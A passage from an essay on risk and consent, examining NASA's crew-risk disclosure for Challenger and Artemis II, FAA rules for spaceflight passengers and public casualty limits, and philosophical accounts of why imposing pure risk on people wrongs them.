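This could have happened without anyone lying. Jones summarises the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan on *Challenger*. She at first suspected that managers had broken the rules, then found that they had followed them. Under its normal procedures, NASA had classed O-ring erosion as an acceptable risk so often that people stopped seeing it as a warning, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. People who sincerely believe that a danger is small can't disclose a large one, but they can still report that some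 of their engineers disagree, just as OceanGate could have told its customers about the bang. Knowing that experts disagree about a risk estimate is useful to a crew even if it can't settle who is right.

NASA's stated odds became more realistic after *Challenger*. In July 2005, when the shuttle flew again after *Columbia*, the agency put the risk at 1 in 100, according to The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005). Working engineers had given Feynman the same figure 19 years earlier.

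### Artemis II and the missing number

Charles Camarda flew on that 2005 mission. Twenty years later he was among the most prominent critics of Artemis II, which launched on 1 April 2026 to carry four astronauts around the Moon in an Orion capsule. The dispute was over the capsule's heat shield. When an uncrewed Orion returned from its first trip to the Moon in 2022, large pieces of the shield had broken off. By the time investigators understood why, the capsule for Artemis II already had a similar shield, and replacing it would have meant a long delay.

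Engineers concluded that the material was not porous enough, so gas built up inside during heating and cracked it. NASA kept the shield but changed the flight path, bringing the capsule in more steeply to avoid the heating that had caused the cracks. Camarda objected that the agency had not tested the new path without a crew. Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reports that Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer, put the chance of the shield failing between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. He also pointed out that NASA knew how to reduce the risk, since it planned a different shield for the next mission. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who took part in NASA's review of the damage, considered the remaining risk acceptable.

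Paul Hill, who led an independent review of the decision to fly, said he had expected to reject NASA's solution but the engineers persuaded him (Stahl, 2026, *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*). He thought outside critics lacked information that had taken his own experts weeks to absorb. In January, two worried former astronauts met the reviewers and NASA's engineers, and afterwards appeared to accept the decision. Hill still said that anyone who called the mission safe failed to understand the risks.

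The Artemis II crew took part in the flight readiness review, the meeting at which managers decide whether to launch, so they had a chance to hear the case for flying and to question it. *Challenger*'s crew had no such chance the night before their launch, when engineers warned against flying. NASA told the public less than it told the Artemis II crew. Its managers refused to publish a loss-of-crew probability for the mission, while its administrator, Jared Isaacman, expressed "full confidence" in the capsule and its heat shield.

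The rocket and capsule had flown together only once, so a precise figure would have implied knowledge that nobody had. That is a respectable reason for withholding the number, and the shuttle's early estimates show that such a figure can do harm. But managers could have published a range and explained why it was wide. Without one, listeners had only the word "confidence" to judge the risk by. The flight could not resolve the dispute either. Even at Pope's most pessimistic figure, the shield would hold four times in five, so a safe return would not show that he had been wrong.

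### Judging the risk before asking for consent

Informing a crew better does not settle whether NASA should offer them the flight. This question becomes pressing for long missions, such as a journey to Mars, because radiation and other hazards would almost certainly exceed the limits in NASA's own health standards. *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (Institute of Medicine, 2014) addresses it.

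The committee rejected two convenient solutions. Loosening the standards just to permit a mission would be arbitrary, because NASA bases them on the best medical evidence it has. Writing a separate, more permissive set for long missions would need some reason why a higher level of risk is acceptable there, and the committee found none that was compelling. That left individual exceptions, which it wanted NASA to grant rarely and by a procedure in three steps:

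- NASA decides whether any mission that breaks the health standards can be ethically acceptable, and writes down the conditions.
- It then decides whether a particular mission meets them.
- Only then does it select a crew and ask each astronaut for an informed decision.

The suggested conditions are that the mission has exceptionally great social value, widely shared benefits and urgency, and that no alternative, such as a robot, would serve as well. NASA should also take every feasible measure to reduce the danger and pay for astronauts' health care for life. It should settle the criteria before it has a specific mission in mind, so that enthusiasm for the mission does not shape them.

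The Institute of Medicine wanted NASA to tell astronauts about the known hazards, the uncertainty in the estimates and the likelihood of dangers nobody has foreseen. It preferred the term "informed decision making" to "informed consent" because astronauts, unlike most patients, are experts who help to analyse the risks. But it doubted that astronauts decide free of pressure, even when they are well informed. Seats are rare, astronauts train for years to get one, and an astronaut who declines to take part in a mission's research can lose her place on the mission.

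One objection is that this is paternalistic. Astronauts are healthy, intelligent adults who understand the hazard better than almost anyone. If one of them would accept a higher chance of cancer in thirty years to walk on Mars, it seems presumptuous for a committee to decide first whether the risk is worth taking.

Consent alone cannot determine which missions are safe enough to fly. More than 6,000 people applied for the eight places in a recent astronaut class, according to the Institute of Medicine. With that many applicants, NASA could probably find a qualified crew for a mission with even odds of death. It would learn almost nothing from their willingness about whether the mission was worth the danger, or whether another year of engineering could halve it. If NASA asked for volunteers first and treated their agreement as sufficient, it would have less reason to do that engineering.

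The complaint is also mistaken because declining to offer a risk is different from forbidding it. A mountaineer can climb alone without anyone's approval, but an astronaut needs NASA to build the rocket, set the safety margins and light the engines. Her consent does not oblige anyone to put her in danger, or settle whether the agency would be acting well if it did. The Institute of Medicine points out that research ethics works the same way, because a review board must find a study's risks appropriate before researchers may invite anyone to join. Her family, the crewmates who depend on her health, and the taxpayers in whose name the agency acts also have a stake.

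These replies work less well for the cancer case. An illness decades later does not endanger the mission or the crew, and lifetime health care would cover the cost of her choice to everyone else. Here NASA's refusal does protect an adult from her own decision. Such protection can also be unfair. Women have a higher estimated risk of cancer from radiation, so sex-specific exposure limits could have kept them off early long missions. NASA would then have learned less about the risks to women and had more reason to exclude them again. The committee argued that NASA should accept some differences in risk between groups so that everyone has a fair chance to fly. This partly concedes the critics' point, because it gives an astronaut's own choice more weight when the danger is mainly hers.

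Even so, somebody has to check the planning before an astronaut commits herself, because she cannot withdraw after launch. This reason has little to do with protecting astronauts from themselves. The Institute of Medicine drew from it a further duty, called fidelity, which holds that because the public cannot share the danger, it should keep sharing the cost of any harm that appears later.

The weak point is that NASA judges the risks of its own missions. It exists to fly missions as well as to keep crews safe, and the committee warned of this conflict of interest and called for independent advice. Without that advice, putting the agency's judgement first can make consent worse, because an official finding that a risk is acceptable encourages astronauts to trust it. NASA had made such a finding about O-ring erosion. The Artemis II heat shield was an engineering matter outside the committee's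 remit, but the committee's tests can be applied to it. NASA had an independent review. It also had a feasible way to lower the risk, an uncrewed flight or a new shield, and chose not to wait. Heat-shield engineers could not determine whether the mission was urgent enough to justify that choice, and the crew's willingness to fly did not settle it either.

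## Why launch rules treat passengers and people on the ground differently

No American agency decides how much danger people who buy a seat on a private rocket may face, though NASA does this for its own astronauts. Since 2004, Congress has left that decision to the passengers, provided the company tells them about the danger and they agree in writing. The rocket could also hurt people on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, sets a maximum risk for them without asking whether they accept it.

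Both sets of rules apply to every licensed commercial launch with private passengers aboard, such as a suborbital flight in which a rocket carries a few people to the edge of space and lands within minutes.

### What the passengers sign

The company's duties come from a federal statute, *§ 50905. License applications and requirements* in the U.S. Code, and from federal regulations, *Human Space Flight Requirements* in the eCFR. Before the company takes a passenger's money or agrees to fly her, it must tell her in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. It must also list each known hazard that could kill or seriously injure her, state that there are other hazards nobody knows about, and give her the safety record of its own vehicle and of earlier vehicles that carried people. She must have a chance to ask questions aloud. She then signs a consent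 form that names the vehicle and states that she understands the risk and is aboard voluntarily.

OceanGate's customers, who signed only after they had paid and travelled to the port, would have been better off under these rules. Unlike passengers, crew members are entitled only to the statement about certification, which they should normally receive before they take the job.

Passengers also give up claims for compensation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), passengers, the company, its contractors and the US government all waive claims against one another, so each bears its own losses.

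The FAA can do little to make a rocket safer for its passengers. Until 1 January 2028, the law bars it from proposing rules on a vehicle's design or operation to protect the people aboard, except to restrict something that has already caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss on a commercial flight. Congress calls this a learning period. It was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times. The exception has applied once, after Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight in 2014, killing one crew member and injuring another, but the FAA issued no new rule. The FAA can start proposing rules in 2028, but it has estimated that the whole process takes about five years.

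In its 2006 rule on human spaceflight, the FAA explained that it had authority to protect crew members because they are part of the system that keeps the public safe. Companies must therefore supply breathable air throughout the cabin, but they must provide a backup oxygen supply only for the flight crew.

### How much the passengers learn

In 2025, the FAA asked for comments on its draft guidance, *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, under which a company need only describe hazards at a "general system level". If the danger lies in an engine's turbopump, the company should state only that the propulsion system has a hazard and describe the risk as catastrophic. The FAA's reasons are that details could reveal trade secrets or breach export controls, and might be too technical for passengers to understand. The last reason is weak, because a layperson can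 understand "this pump failed twice in testing" at least as easily as "a hazard exists in the propulsion system", and would learn far more from the first.

The vehicle's safety record can also omit a lot. It must include any event that killed or seriously injured someone, or that the FAA judges to have posed a high risk of doing so. It need not include a malfunction of a safety-critical system on that basis alone, or development tests done before the flights that verify the vehicle. If a spacecraft's passengers heard a bang like the one aboard *Titan*, it might enter the record only if the FAA classed it as high-risk. Even then, the company could tell later passengers only that the cause was a structural problem.

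The draft is otherwise strict. Nobody under 18 can consent, even with a parent's permission, and the company must do the explaining itself. If a mishap after the passenger signs makes the safety record look worse, the company should tell her before she flies.

The rules don't expressly require an estimate of a passenger's chance of dying, such as the loss-of-crew probability that NASA calculates. A passenger could try to work one out from the flight record. The Congressional Research Service counted 36 commercial suborbital launches with people aboard by May 2025, including the fatal SpaceShipTwo flight. That is a failure rate of 2.8 per cent, but with so few flights, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a constant risk runs from about 1 in 7 to 1 in 1,400. The record also combines different rockets built by different companies.

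*FAA's Informed Consent Rules Leave Space Tourists Flying Blind* (2025), by the Canadian law firm Procido LLP, argues that passengers are told too little, especially about long-term health risks. It points out that the definition of a fatal injury covers only deaths within 30 days of an accident, so a death from radiation-induced cancer three years later would not count. The firm also objects that the FAA has no standard for which risks are important enough to disclose, so two companies could describe the same danger quite differently. It wants companies to tell passengers that they are taking part in an experiment and that some harms may appear years later.

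Procido goes too far in reading "known" hazards as only those with complete scientific proof. A company that knows spaceflight can damage astronauts' eyesight can hardly call the hazard unknown just because its long-term effects are uncertain. The complaint about timing is better founded, because the rules concern the risks of launch and reentry, while radiation and weightlessness do most of their damage in between. This matters much more for a long stay in orbit than for a flight of a few minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Space Tourism* adds that researchers have barely studied how spaceflight affects untrained passengers.

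The Alliance for Space Development, a coalition of advocacy groups that supports the industry, defends the present arrangement in *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*. It compares spaceflight to an extreme sport and argues that engineers will make it safer by flying often and learning from the results. It notes that early airlines carried paying passengers for two decades with little or no regulation. It also argues that the FAA does not need new powers when it has not used the ones it has.

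This is a reasonable case against certifying rockets as if they were airliners, but it doesn't address Procido's proposal for fuller disclosure without new safety standards. The Alliance's argument depends on passengers being "fully informed", so the Alliance has good reason to support better disclosure.

### The limits for everyone else

People on the ground receive no disclosure and sign nothing. The eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* allows an operator to launch only if the risk to the public stays within certain limits. The collective limit is 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. Analysts calculate this figure by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure, then adding the results. The individual limit is a 1 in a million chance per launch that any particular member of the public becomes a casualty. Both limits cover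 falling debris, toxic gas and blast. People in aircraft have separate protection, and neither limit covers the rocket's passengers.

The two limits are connected, because adding up everyone's individual chance of harm gives the expected casualties. If 100 people each face the maximum individual risk, their combined risk equals the collective limit. A launch can still meet one limit and fail the other.

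Suppose a rocket's route takes it past a town of 100,000 people. The rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking up where debris could reach the town, and if it does, the debris would injure 0.2 people on average. The expected casualties are 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, twice the collective limit. But if the debris is equally likely to hit anyone, each resident's chance of injury is only 1 in 500 million. Now suppose the company moves to a desert site where the only person in danger is a rancher near the launch pad, whose chance of injury is 5 in a million. The expected casualties are far below the collective limit, but the rancher's risk is five times the individual limit.

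| | Individual risk | Expected casualties | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit per launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | |
| Route past the town | 1 in 500,000,000 | 0.0002 | Fails the collective limit |
| Site near the ranch | 1 in 200,000 | 0.000005 | Fails the individual limit |

If only the collective limit applied, a company could put one household in serious danger, because a single household adds so little to the total risk. The individual limit alone would allow the company to spread a small risk over millions of people until someone was likely to be hurt.

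An average can also hide a possible catastrophe. A 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person and a 1 in 10 million chance of injuring 1,000 both come to 0.0001 expected casualties. The regulations therefore also require operators to guard against disasters. An operator can do this by using a system that aborts the flight, by demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable enough, or by showing that no foreseeable failure, however unlikely, would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. In the example, a break-up near the town would cause 0.2 expected casualties, 200 times the threshold, so the company would have to use one of the other methods.

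### Risk over many launches

These limits apply to each launch separately, so the total risk grows with the number of flights. FLYING Magazine reports a projection of more than 4,000 commercial space operations over the next decade. If 4,000 launches and reentries each used the full collective allowance, the expected number of casualties would be 0.4. That means about a one in three chance of hurting at least one person, assuming each accident hurt only one person. Actual operations may well be safer than the limit allows.

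The risk to one person can build up faster. If a site launches 100 rockets a year, each at the individual risk limit, someone living at the most exposed spot has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death or serious injury each year. Over 30 years, the chance reaches about 3 in 1,000. Every launch would comply with section 450.101, which does not cap the yearly total.

The FAA had a rolling limit on the risk to aircraft from debris. According to Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy*, it is dropping that limit as launches become more frequent. A limit on total risk matters most when launches are frequent.

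### How the limits can change

Regulators chose these limits and can change them. Earlier rules set separate limits of 3 in 100,000 expected casualties each for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016, the FAA replaced these with a single limit for all three hazards together, now 1 in 10,000. The total risk allowed hardly changed, but a launch whose danger came almost entirely from debris could pose about three times as much risk as before.

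In March 2026, a committee of industry and government members asked the FAA to consider raising the limits again. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026) argues that the limits, which are more than 15 years old, may be holding back launches the country needs. It adds that operators must now count the risk to more ships at sea within the same limits. The FAA had suggested an alternative, an annual risk budget for the whole industry based on the industry's value to the nation, but the committee could not agree on any approach. An annual budget would at least cap the total risk as the number of launches grows. A broader overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027, according to Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026).

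Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes some smaller changes already under way, including one for vehicles that fall out of orbit uncontrolled. Operators could skip calculating the casualties from each failure if they showed that the vehicle would break into pieces too small and scattered to hurt several people at once. The FAA expects this to be just as safe and to save each applicant about 60 hours of work.

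An operator that can't meet a rule may also ask for a waiver, which the FAA can grant if it serves the public interest and does not jeopardise public safety. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee reported that every operator of a reentry vehicle has to seek a waiver from the 0.001 threshold. Since May 2026, under its *Policy Statement on its Practice for Publishing Waivers* (2026), the FAA has published only approved waivers that set a precedent, and not later waivers of the same rule on the same grounds. This makes it hard for residents to know how often the FAA waives the rules that protect them.

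### Do people accept a thousand times more voluntary risk?

Launch rules let passengers accept almost any risk but limit the risk to any one person on the ground to 1 in a million. The best-known evidence that the public wants such a difference comes from *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies through trial and error. If so, accident statistics would show how much risk people accept.

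Starr calculated the deaths per person-hour of exposure to each activity, then put a dollar value on its benefit. He valued voluntary activities such as hunting, skiing and private flying by what participants spent on them, and involuntary ones such as electric power by how much he estimated they added to a person's income. The voluntary activities were about 1,000 times as dangerous as involuntary ones with a similar benefit. He concluded that people accept about that much more risk when they choose it themselves.

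The accident figures show the risks people lived with, but they don't show whether people accepted those risks. A tenant who breathes a refinery's fumes because she can't afford to move counts the same in the statistics as a contented neighbour. Starr's division of activities into voluntary and involuntary is also debatable. He treated driving as voluntary, although many people have no other way to get to work.

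For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants judged most of the current risks too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable levels. They did tolerate more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar ones and from those they felt able to control.

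Involuntary risks often have other qualities that people dislike. Nuclear power, for instance, is involuntary for people who live near a plant, but it also fills many of them with dread, is hard for them to understand or control, and could kill many people at once. Skiing is the opposite in nearly every respect, so Starr's comparison can't separate the effect of choice from the effects of these other differences. Slovic and Fischhoff later suggested that much of the apparent aversion to involuntary risk might be an aversion to these other qualities.

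The survey's sample was small and far from representative, and people may answer a questionnaire differently from how they behave. But the problem with Starr's comparison doesn't depend on the survey, so his factor of 1,000 is poor evidence of how much stricter a limit on involuntary risk should be. In 2014, the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety took public feeling into account in another way, recommending that limits on public risk be consistent with those of other regulators after allowing for "outrage" factors.

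A better argument for a stricter public limit doesn't depend on how people feel about risk. A passenger can decide whether the trip is worth the danger to her and stay at home if it isn't. The regulator has to choose one limit for everybody near the launch site, including people who would refuse any such risk and those who gain nothing from the flight. It should therefore choose a lower limit than many of them would accept for a trip of their own. How much lower is a matter of judgement. NASA allows up to a 1 in 270 chance of losing a crew, which is about 3,700 times the individual limit for the public, and there is no limit on the risk to private passengers.

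### A smaller gap in Britain

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, draws a much smaller distinction. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as generally intolerable for workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society, the figure was 1 in 10,000. Workers get wages and training in return for the extra risk, and they can leave, at least in principle.

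American launch rules set a similar tenfold difference in risk limits. People who must be at or beside a launch site during a launch to do other work may face an individual risk of up to 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in a million for the rest of the public. Like British workers, they have some connection with the hazard, but that connection falls well short of consent.

The American limit for the public looks much stricter than the British one because it applies to a single launch. At a site with 100 launches a year, the maximum risk comes to about 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as the British figure. The American total also includes serious injuries, so the risk of death alone would be lower. British operators must also keep reducing the risk below the limit until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The British regulator calls a risk broadly acceptable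 only at around 1 in a million a year, for workers and the public alike. Section 450.101 contains no comparable duty to reduce risk further once a launch meets its limits.

In a 1988 document on nuclear power stations, the British regulator explained that "tolerability" did not mean "acceptability". People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for certain benefits and trust that someone is controlling it properly. This is a reasonable attitude towards a well-run power station, but a regulator can't establish from a calculated probability that residents hold it.

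A cap on public risk substitutes for consent when it would be impossible to get everyone's agreement. It can protect people better than consent would, because it covers residents who don't know about the launch or understand its danger. But the rancher cannot refuse the risk. If the FAA proposes a higher limit, she can submit a comment, and the agency can raise the limit anyway after considering it. The law does not treat her as having consented. Unlike the passenger, she has not waived any claims, so she can still seek compensation if debris injures her.

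## What is wrong with exposing people to risk without asking them

The rancher beside the launch pad may live there for thirty years without any debris landing near her. If so, the launch company never injures her, and it is not obvious what complaint she has. Philosophers usually approach this question through a simpler case. While a woman is asleep, her housemate loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at her head and pulls the trigger for fun. The gun does not fire, he never does it again, and she never finds out.

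The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called this a pure risk, meaning one that never turns into harm. Almost everyone thinks the housemate still wronged the sleeper. Smith (2024) argues in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that the housemate also seems to have violated her rights. Wherever the bullet was, no amount of fun could justify the game, a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could fairly punish him for it.

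### Why pure risk is hard to explain

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, concludes that being at risk is harmful in a small range of cases at most, so harm cannot explain why risk matters in all the others. On the standard definition Bowen uses, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The sleeper wakes up in the same health and with the same plans, so the risk itself did not harm her. If the housemate confesses at breakfast, she may become afraid, buy a lock or move out, but those harms follow from learning about the game, which was wrong even if she never heard of it.

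*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) sets out a more radical argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work develop a severe lung disease. If the world is deterministic, each man's constitution already settles whether he will fall ill. The 25 per cent figure describes the group and reflects how little anyone knows about its members. The risk itself does nothing to the men who stay well. Similarly, once the revolver's cylinder stops, the bullet is either under the hammer or it isn't, and the sleeper was lucky only in the sense that nobody knew which.

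If Perry is right, the wrong must lie in what the housemate did given what he knew, not in any effect on the sleeper. In *What's Wrong with Risk*, Parr and Slavny (2019) also place the wrong at the time when the person acts, holding that people who take such risks do wrong "when they cast the dice, not just when they turn up snake eyes".

Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, proposes that risking someone's death is wrong because killing her would be wrong. This fits how people talk, since anyone asked what was wrong with the game would probably reply that he could have killed her. It also fits the fact that imposing a risk is worse when causing the harm would be worse. Risking someone's life, for example, is worse than running an equal risk of breaking her finger.

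This seems right, but it does little to explain why people resent a risk that someone else chose for them when they would happily take an equal risk themselves. Other philosophers have looked for the wrong in the relationship between the person who imposes the risk and the person who bears it.

### Control, justification, options and power

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) review four such accounts before proposing their own. Aaron James argues that people have a basic interest in avoiding certain risks, especially when they can't control their own exposure. The housemate could have respected this interest by letting the sleeper decide whether to put the gun to her own head. But a thunderstorm also exposes her to a danger she can't control, and it doesn't wrong her. James needs to explain what is special about another person taking control, and the sleeper's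 interest in having control herself doesn't explain this.

Rahul Kumar's answer comes from contractualism, the theory that people act rightly when they can justify what they do to each person it affects. A pedestrian is entitled to expect that drivers will keep the danger to her within limits she could reasonably accept. A drunk driver who speeds past and misses her has disregarded that expectation, and so has failed to treat her as someone to whom he owes a justification. This explains why an ordinary careful driver, who stays within those limits, does not wrong her. But whether a driver wrongs her depends almost entirely on where the reasonable limits lie, and we cannot work that out from her entitlement to expect that drivers will respect them.

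John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk on someone to laying traps across her path. Even if she misses them all, she had fewer safe routes, and someone else decided which ones to take away. Oberdiek thinks this reduces her autonomy, since autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. Parr and Slavny object that such an account fails in a deterministic world. If the gun was never going to fire, there was no trap in the sleeper's path, even though her housemate did not know that. She was also asleep throughout and had no choice to make.

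Maria Paola Ferretti drops the demanding idea of autonomy and considers which options remain open to a person in combination. A family near a chemical works can still grow vegetables, and may still stay healthy, but perhaps cannot count on doing both. Ferretti holds that respecting people as moral agents requires leaving them a certain measure of freedom, which risk can reduce.

Maheshwari and Nyholm object that a list of options leaves out who controls those options. They borrow an example from republican political theory, which defines freedom as independence from other people's arbitrary power. A slave with a kind master may be able to do whatever he likes, but he is not free, because the master could change his mind. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination. It exists when one person can interfere in another's choices at will and with impunity, and the other person has no control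 over how that power is used.

Maheshwari and Nyholm's main example is from March 2020, when cleaning contractors sent workers into offices used by people with Covid-19 without telling the workers. The company that occupied the offices took great care to inform and protect its technology and finance staff. A cleaner in a similar position at another company did not catch the virus, but she asked, "So who guarantees my safety?" She could not expose her employers to a comparable danger, could not easily leave without losing her income, and had no way to check their decisions. Maheshwari and Nyholm look for these features in a dominating risk, and they also find them in the complaints of residents of Chandler, Arizona, about self-driving car trials. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the same idea to anyone who depends on other people's decisions about an AI system but has no part in them.

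One objection is that the domination account applies to too many ordinary activities. Every driver is to some extent at the mercy of every other driver, and a frisbee player in a park can endanger strangers at will. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination counts against these activities too, but that their benefits usually outweigh it. The account also seems to miss some wrongful risks. It is wrong for a parent to smoke in a small flat with children, or for someone to play Russian roulette on a sleeping dog, but republican freedom is an ideal for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that something other than domination may explain why these acts are wrong.

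The roulette game is also a difficult case because the housemate could go to prison for attempted murder. He therefore does not obviously act with impunity, and a strict reading of Pettit's definition would not count him as dominating anyone. Maheshwari and Nyholm avoid this by counting even a single reckless act between equals as domination, but then a drunk driver whom the police are about to arrest also counts as dominating others. The account is more convincing about employers, companies and governments, whose power lasts after any particular danger has passed.

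The five accounts can come apart when the person who imposes a risk is careful, when the risk is small, or when the risk-bearer benefits from it:

| Account | The imposer is careful | The risk is small | The risk-bearer gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| James: control | Helps if it lowers her exposure or gives her a say | Her complaint is weaker | She still lacks control |
| Kumar: justification to each person | She usually has no complaint | Acceptable within reasonable limits | The risk is easier to justify to her |
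| Oberdiek: autonomy | More of her options stay safe | Her choices hardly narrow | Helps if she gains worthwhile options, though someone else chose |
| Ferretti: freedom | Matters through its effect on her options | She loses little freedom | New options can offset lost ones |
| Maheshwari and Nyholm: domination | Not enough if nobody can hold the imposer to it | The imposer's power remains | Her complaint about power remains |

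Kumar explains why a company that imposes a modest risk with great care may not need anyone's permission. James and the domination theorists better explain why people might still want to be asked. These positions are compatible if people can object separately to the size of the danger and to who decided on it. A safer rocket would reduce the danger to the rancher but still leave her without a say.

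### A right that would forbid making toast

If everyone had a right not to be exposed to risk by others, the sleeper would be protected, but nearly everything people do exposes someone to some risk. In Smith's example, a man puts bread in his toaster, and there is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that this starts a fire in which his neighbour dies. If the neighbour has an absolute right against all such risks, the man may not make toast, and nobody may drive, cook or keep a dog. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

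The obvious fix is to limit the right to risks above a certain size. Smith tests a threshold of 1 in 500,000 with a variation on the roulette game. The housemate picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, one of which is loaded with a single bullet, then spins the cylinder and fires at the sleeper. Each gun has six chambers, so her chance of dying is 1 in 600,000. That is below the threshold, so the game is allowed, but a bystander could still justifiably stop it by force, and the housemate would still have no excuse for playing it.

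Thresholds also go wrong when many people share a danger. Smith adapts an example from McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. In Smith's version, dumping it in a pond would give his one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, while pouring it into a river would give each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping it in the pond violates a right. Yet pouring it into the river would harm one person on average, a thousand times the expected harm from using the pond, and if the individual risks are independent, the chance of harming at least one person is about 63 per cent. American launch rules deal with this by capping the total expected casualties as well as each person's risk. A cap on the total works as regulation, but it is hard to express as a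 right belonging to any one person downstream.

The philosopher Sune Holm asks why a right should have a threshold. Stealing a hairpin infringes the owner's property rights just as stealing a car does, and nobody sets a minimum value below which theft is allowed. Defenders of a threshold need to explain why risk is different and where the line falls.

Robert Nozick, who raised the roulette problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), suggested that ordinary risky activities are valuable to society and a normal part of life, while roulette is neither. Smith doubts that this explains the difference. Using a toaster would not become like firing at a sleeping neighbour if toasters were rare, and a village could not make roulette acceptable by playing it on its members for centuries.

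Smith proposes a different kind of threshold, based on how much explanation the harm would need. If the housemate's gun went off, nobody would ask how that could have happened, however many revolvers he chose from, because the bullet had to be in one of them. If a neighbour died because a man made toast, people would look for an explanation, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or some reason the man failed to raise the alarm. On this view, people have a right not to be exposed to a danger if the harm would be a normal result of the act, even if it is improbable.

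The idea separates roulette from toast, but it is less reassuring about complex machines. When a space shuttle broke apart, investigators looked for a special explanation and found one in a stiffened rubber ring. Yet estimates made in hindsight put the first shuttle flight's chance of killing its crew at about 1 in 12. If every such failure counts as abnormal because it needs explaining, a very dangerous rocket could pass Smith's test. Smith leaves room for a combined view, on which people also have a right against high probabilities of harm. Technology seems to require that view, but it brings back the question of how high a probability is too high.

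### Rights that can give way

McCarthy thinks the search for a threshold is a mistake. He holds that people have a right against every imposed risk, but that others may sometimes infringe it. He compares this right to a property right. If a woman needs a drug to survive, and the only supply belongs to a neighbour who is away on holiday, she may take some. She infringes his right to the drug and should compensate him, but she doesn't act wrongly. Steigleder also relies on this distinction between infringing a right and violating it. He holds that people have a right against risks of relevant harm imposed without sufficient reason, and also, within limits, a right to do things that endanger others.

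McCarthy holds that infringing a right is permissible, roughly, when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one in ten chance of a harm of ten units counts the same as a certain harm of one unit. A tiny risk needs only a small benefit to justify it, so people may cook and drive. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to very high levels of radiation is so serious that no benefit would justify it, except in cases such as self-defence.

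This replaces a sharp line with a sliding scale, and it deals well with the chemical, since pouring it into the river infringes a million rights. Critics object to what they call the "cheapening of rights". If a man infringes all his neighbours' rights for a slice of toast, then a mild preference can outweigh a right. McCarthy is unworried, and suspects that people take very small risks to very large numbers of people less seriously than they should.

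He has more trouble with the roulette game. Suppose a man enjoys a Sunday drive that gives someone beside the road a one in a million chance of death, and would get just as much pleasure from playing Russian roulette on someone with a million-chamber gun. The risks and pleasures are equal, but only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy suggests that the man's intentions may account for this, because the player means to impose a risk while the driver merely foresees one. Smith replies with a case in which the man's toaster is broken and a third party offers him a slice of toast if he plays the low-risk game on his neighbour. The game is still about as bad as before, even though the man agrees to play only because he wants the toast.

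McCarthy also holds that people ought normally to ask before they infringe a right, even if they may go ahead when the answer is no. They are excused when asking would be too burdensome, as it often is with risk, because there are too many people to ask or nobody knows exactly who will be in danger. This excuse is sensible for cooking, but with a large technology it means that the duty to ask weakens as the number of people at risk grows. A company that endangers a whole country would then have a better excuse for not asking than one that endangers a single street.

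### Paying people for bearing a risk

Compensation offers another way to permit risky acts without ignoring the rights of the people put at risk. Nozick considered allowing such acts as long as those responsible compensate anyone they harm, and also considered banning them. According to a summary of the debate from Stockholm University, neither solution is entirely satisfactory. A ban on everything risky brings back the paralysis. Compensation after the fact lets people do frightening things to others as long as they pay, and fear is hard to compensate because it also affects people who are never injured.

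McCarthy compares two ways to compensate people for a risk. Suppose a factory gives each of 10,000 people a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000. It could pay everyone $10 in advance, which is the value of the risk to someone who cares only about the average result. Or it could pay nothing now and promise $100,000 to anyone who suffers the loss. The expected cost is $100,000 either way. McCarthy calls the second arrangement the Natural Lottery Rule and thinks it should govern most risks. It needs far fewer payments, and nobody has to work out the probability in advance. He argues that it compensates even the people who are never paid, because the promise leaves them no worse off whatever happens.

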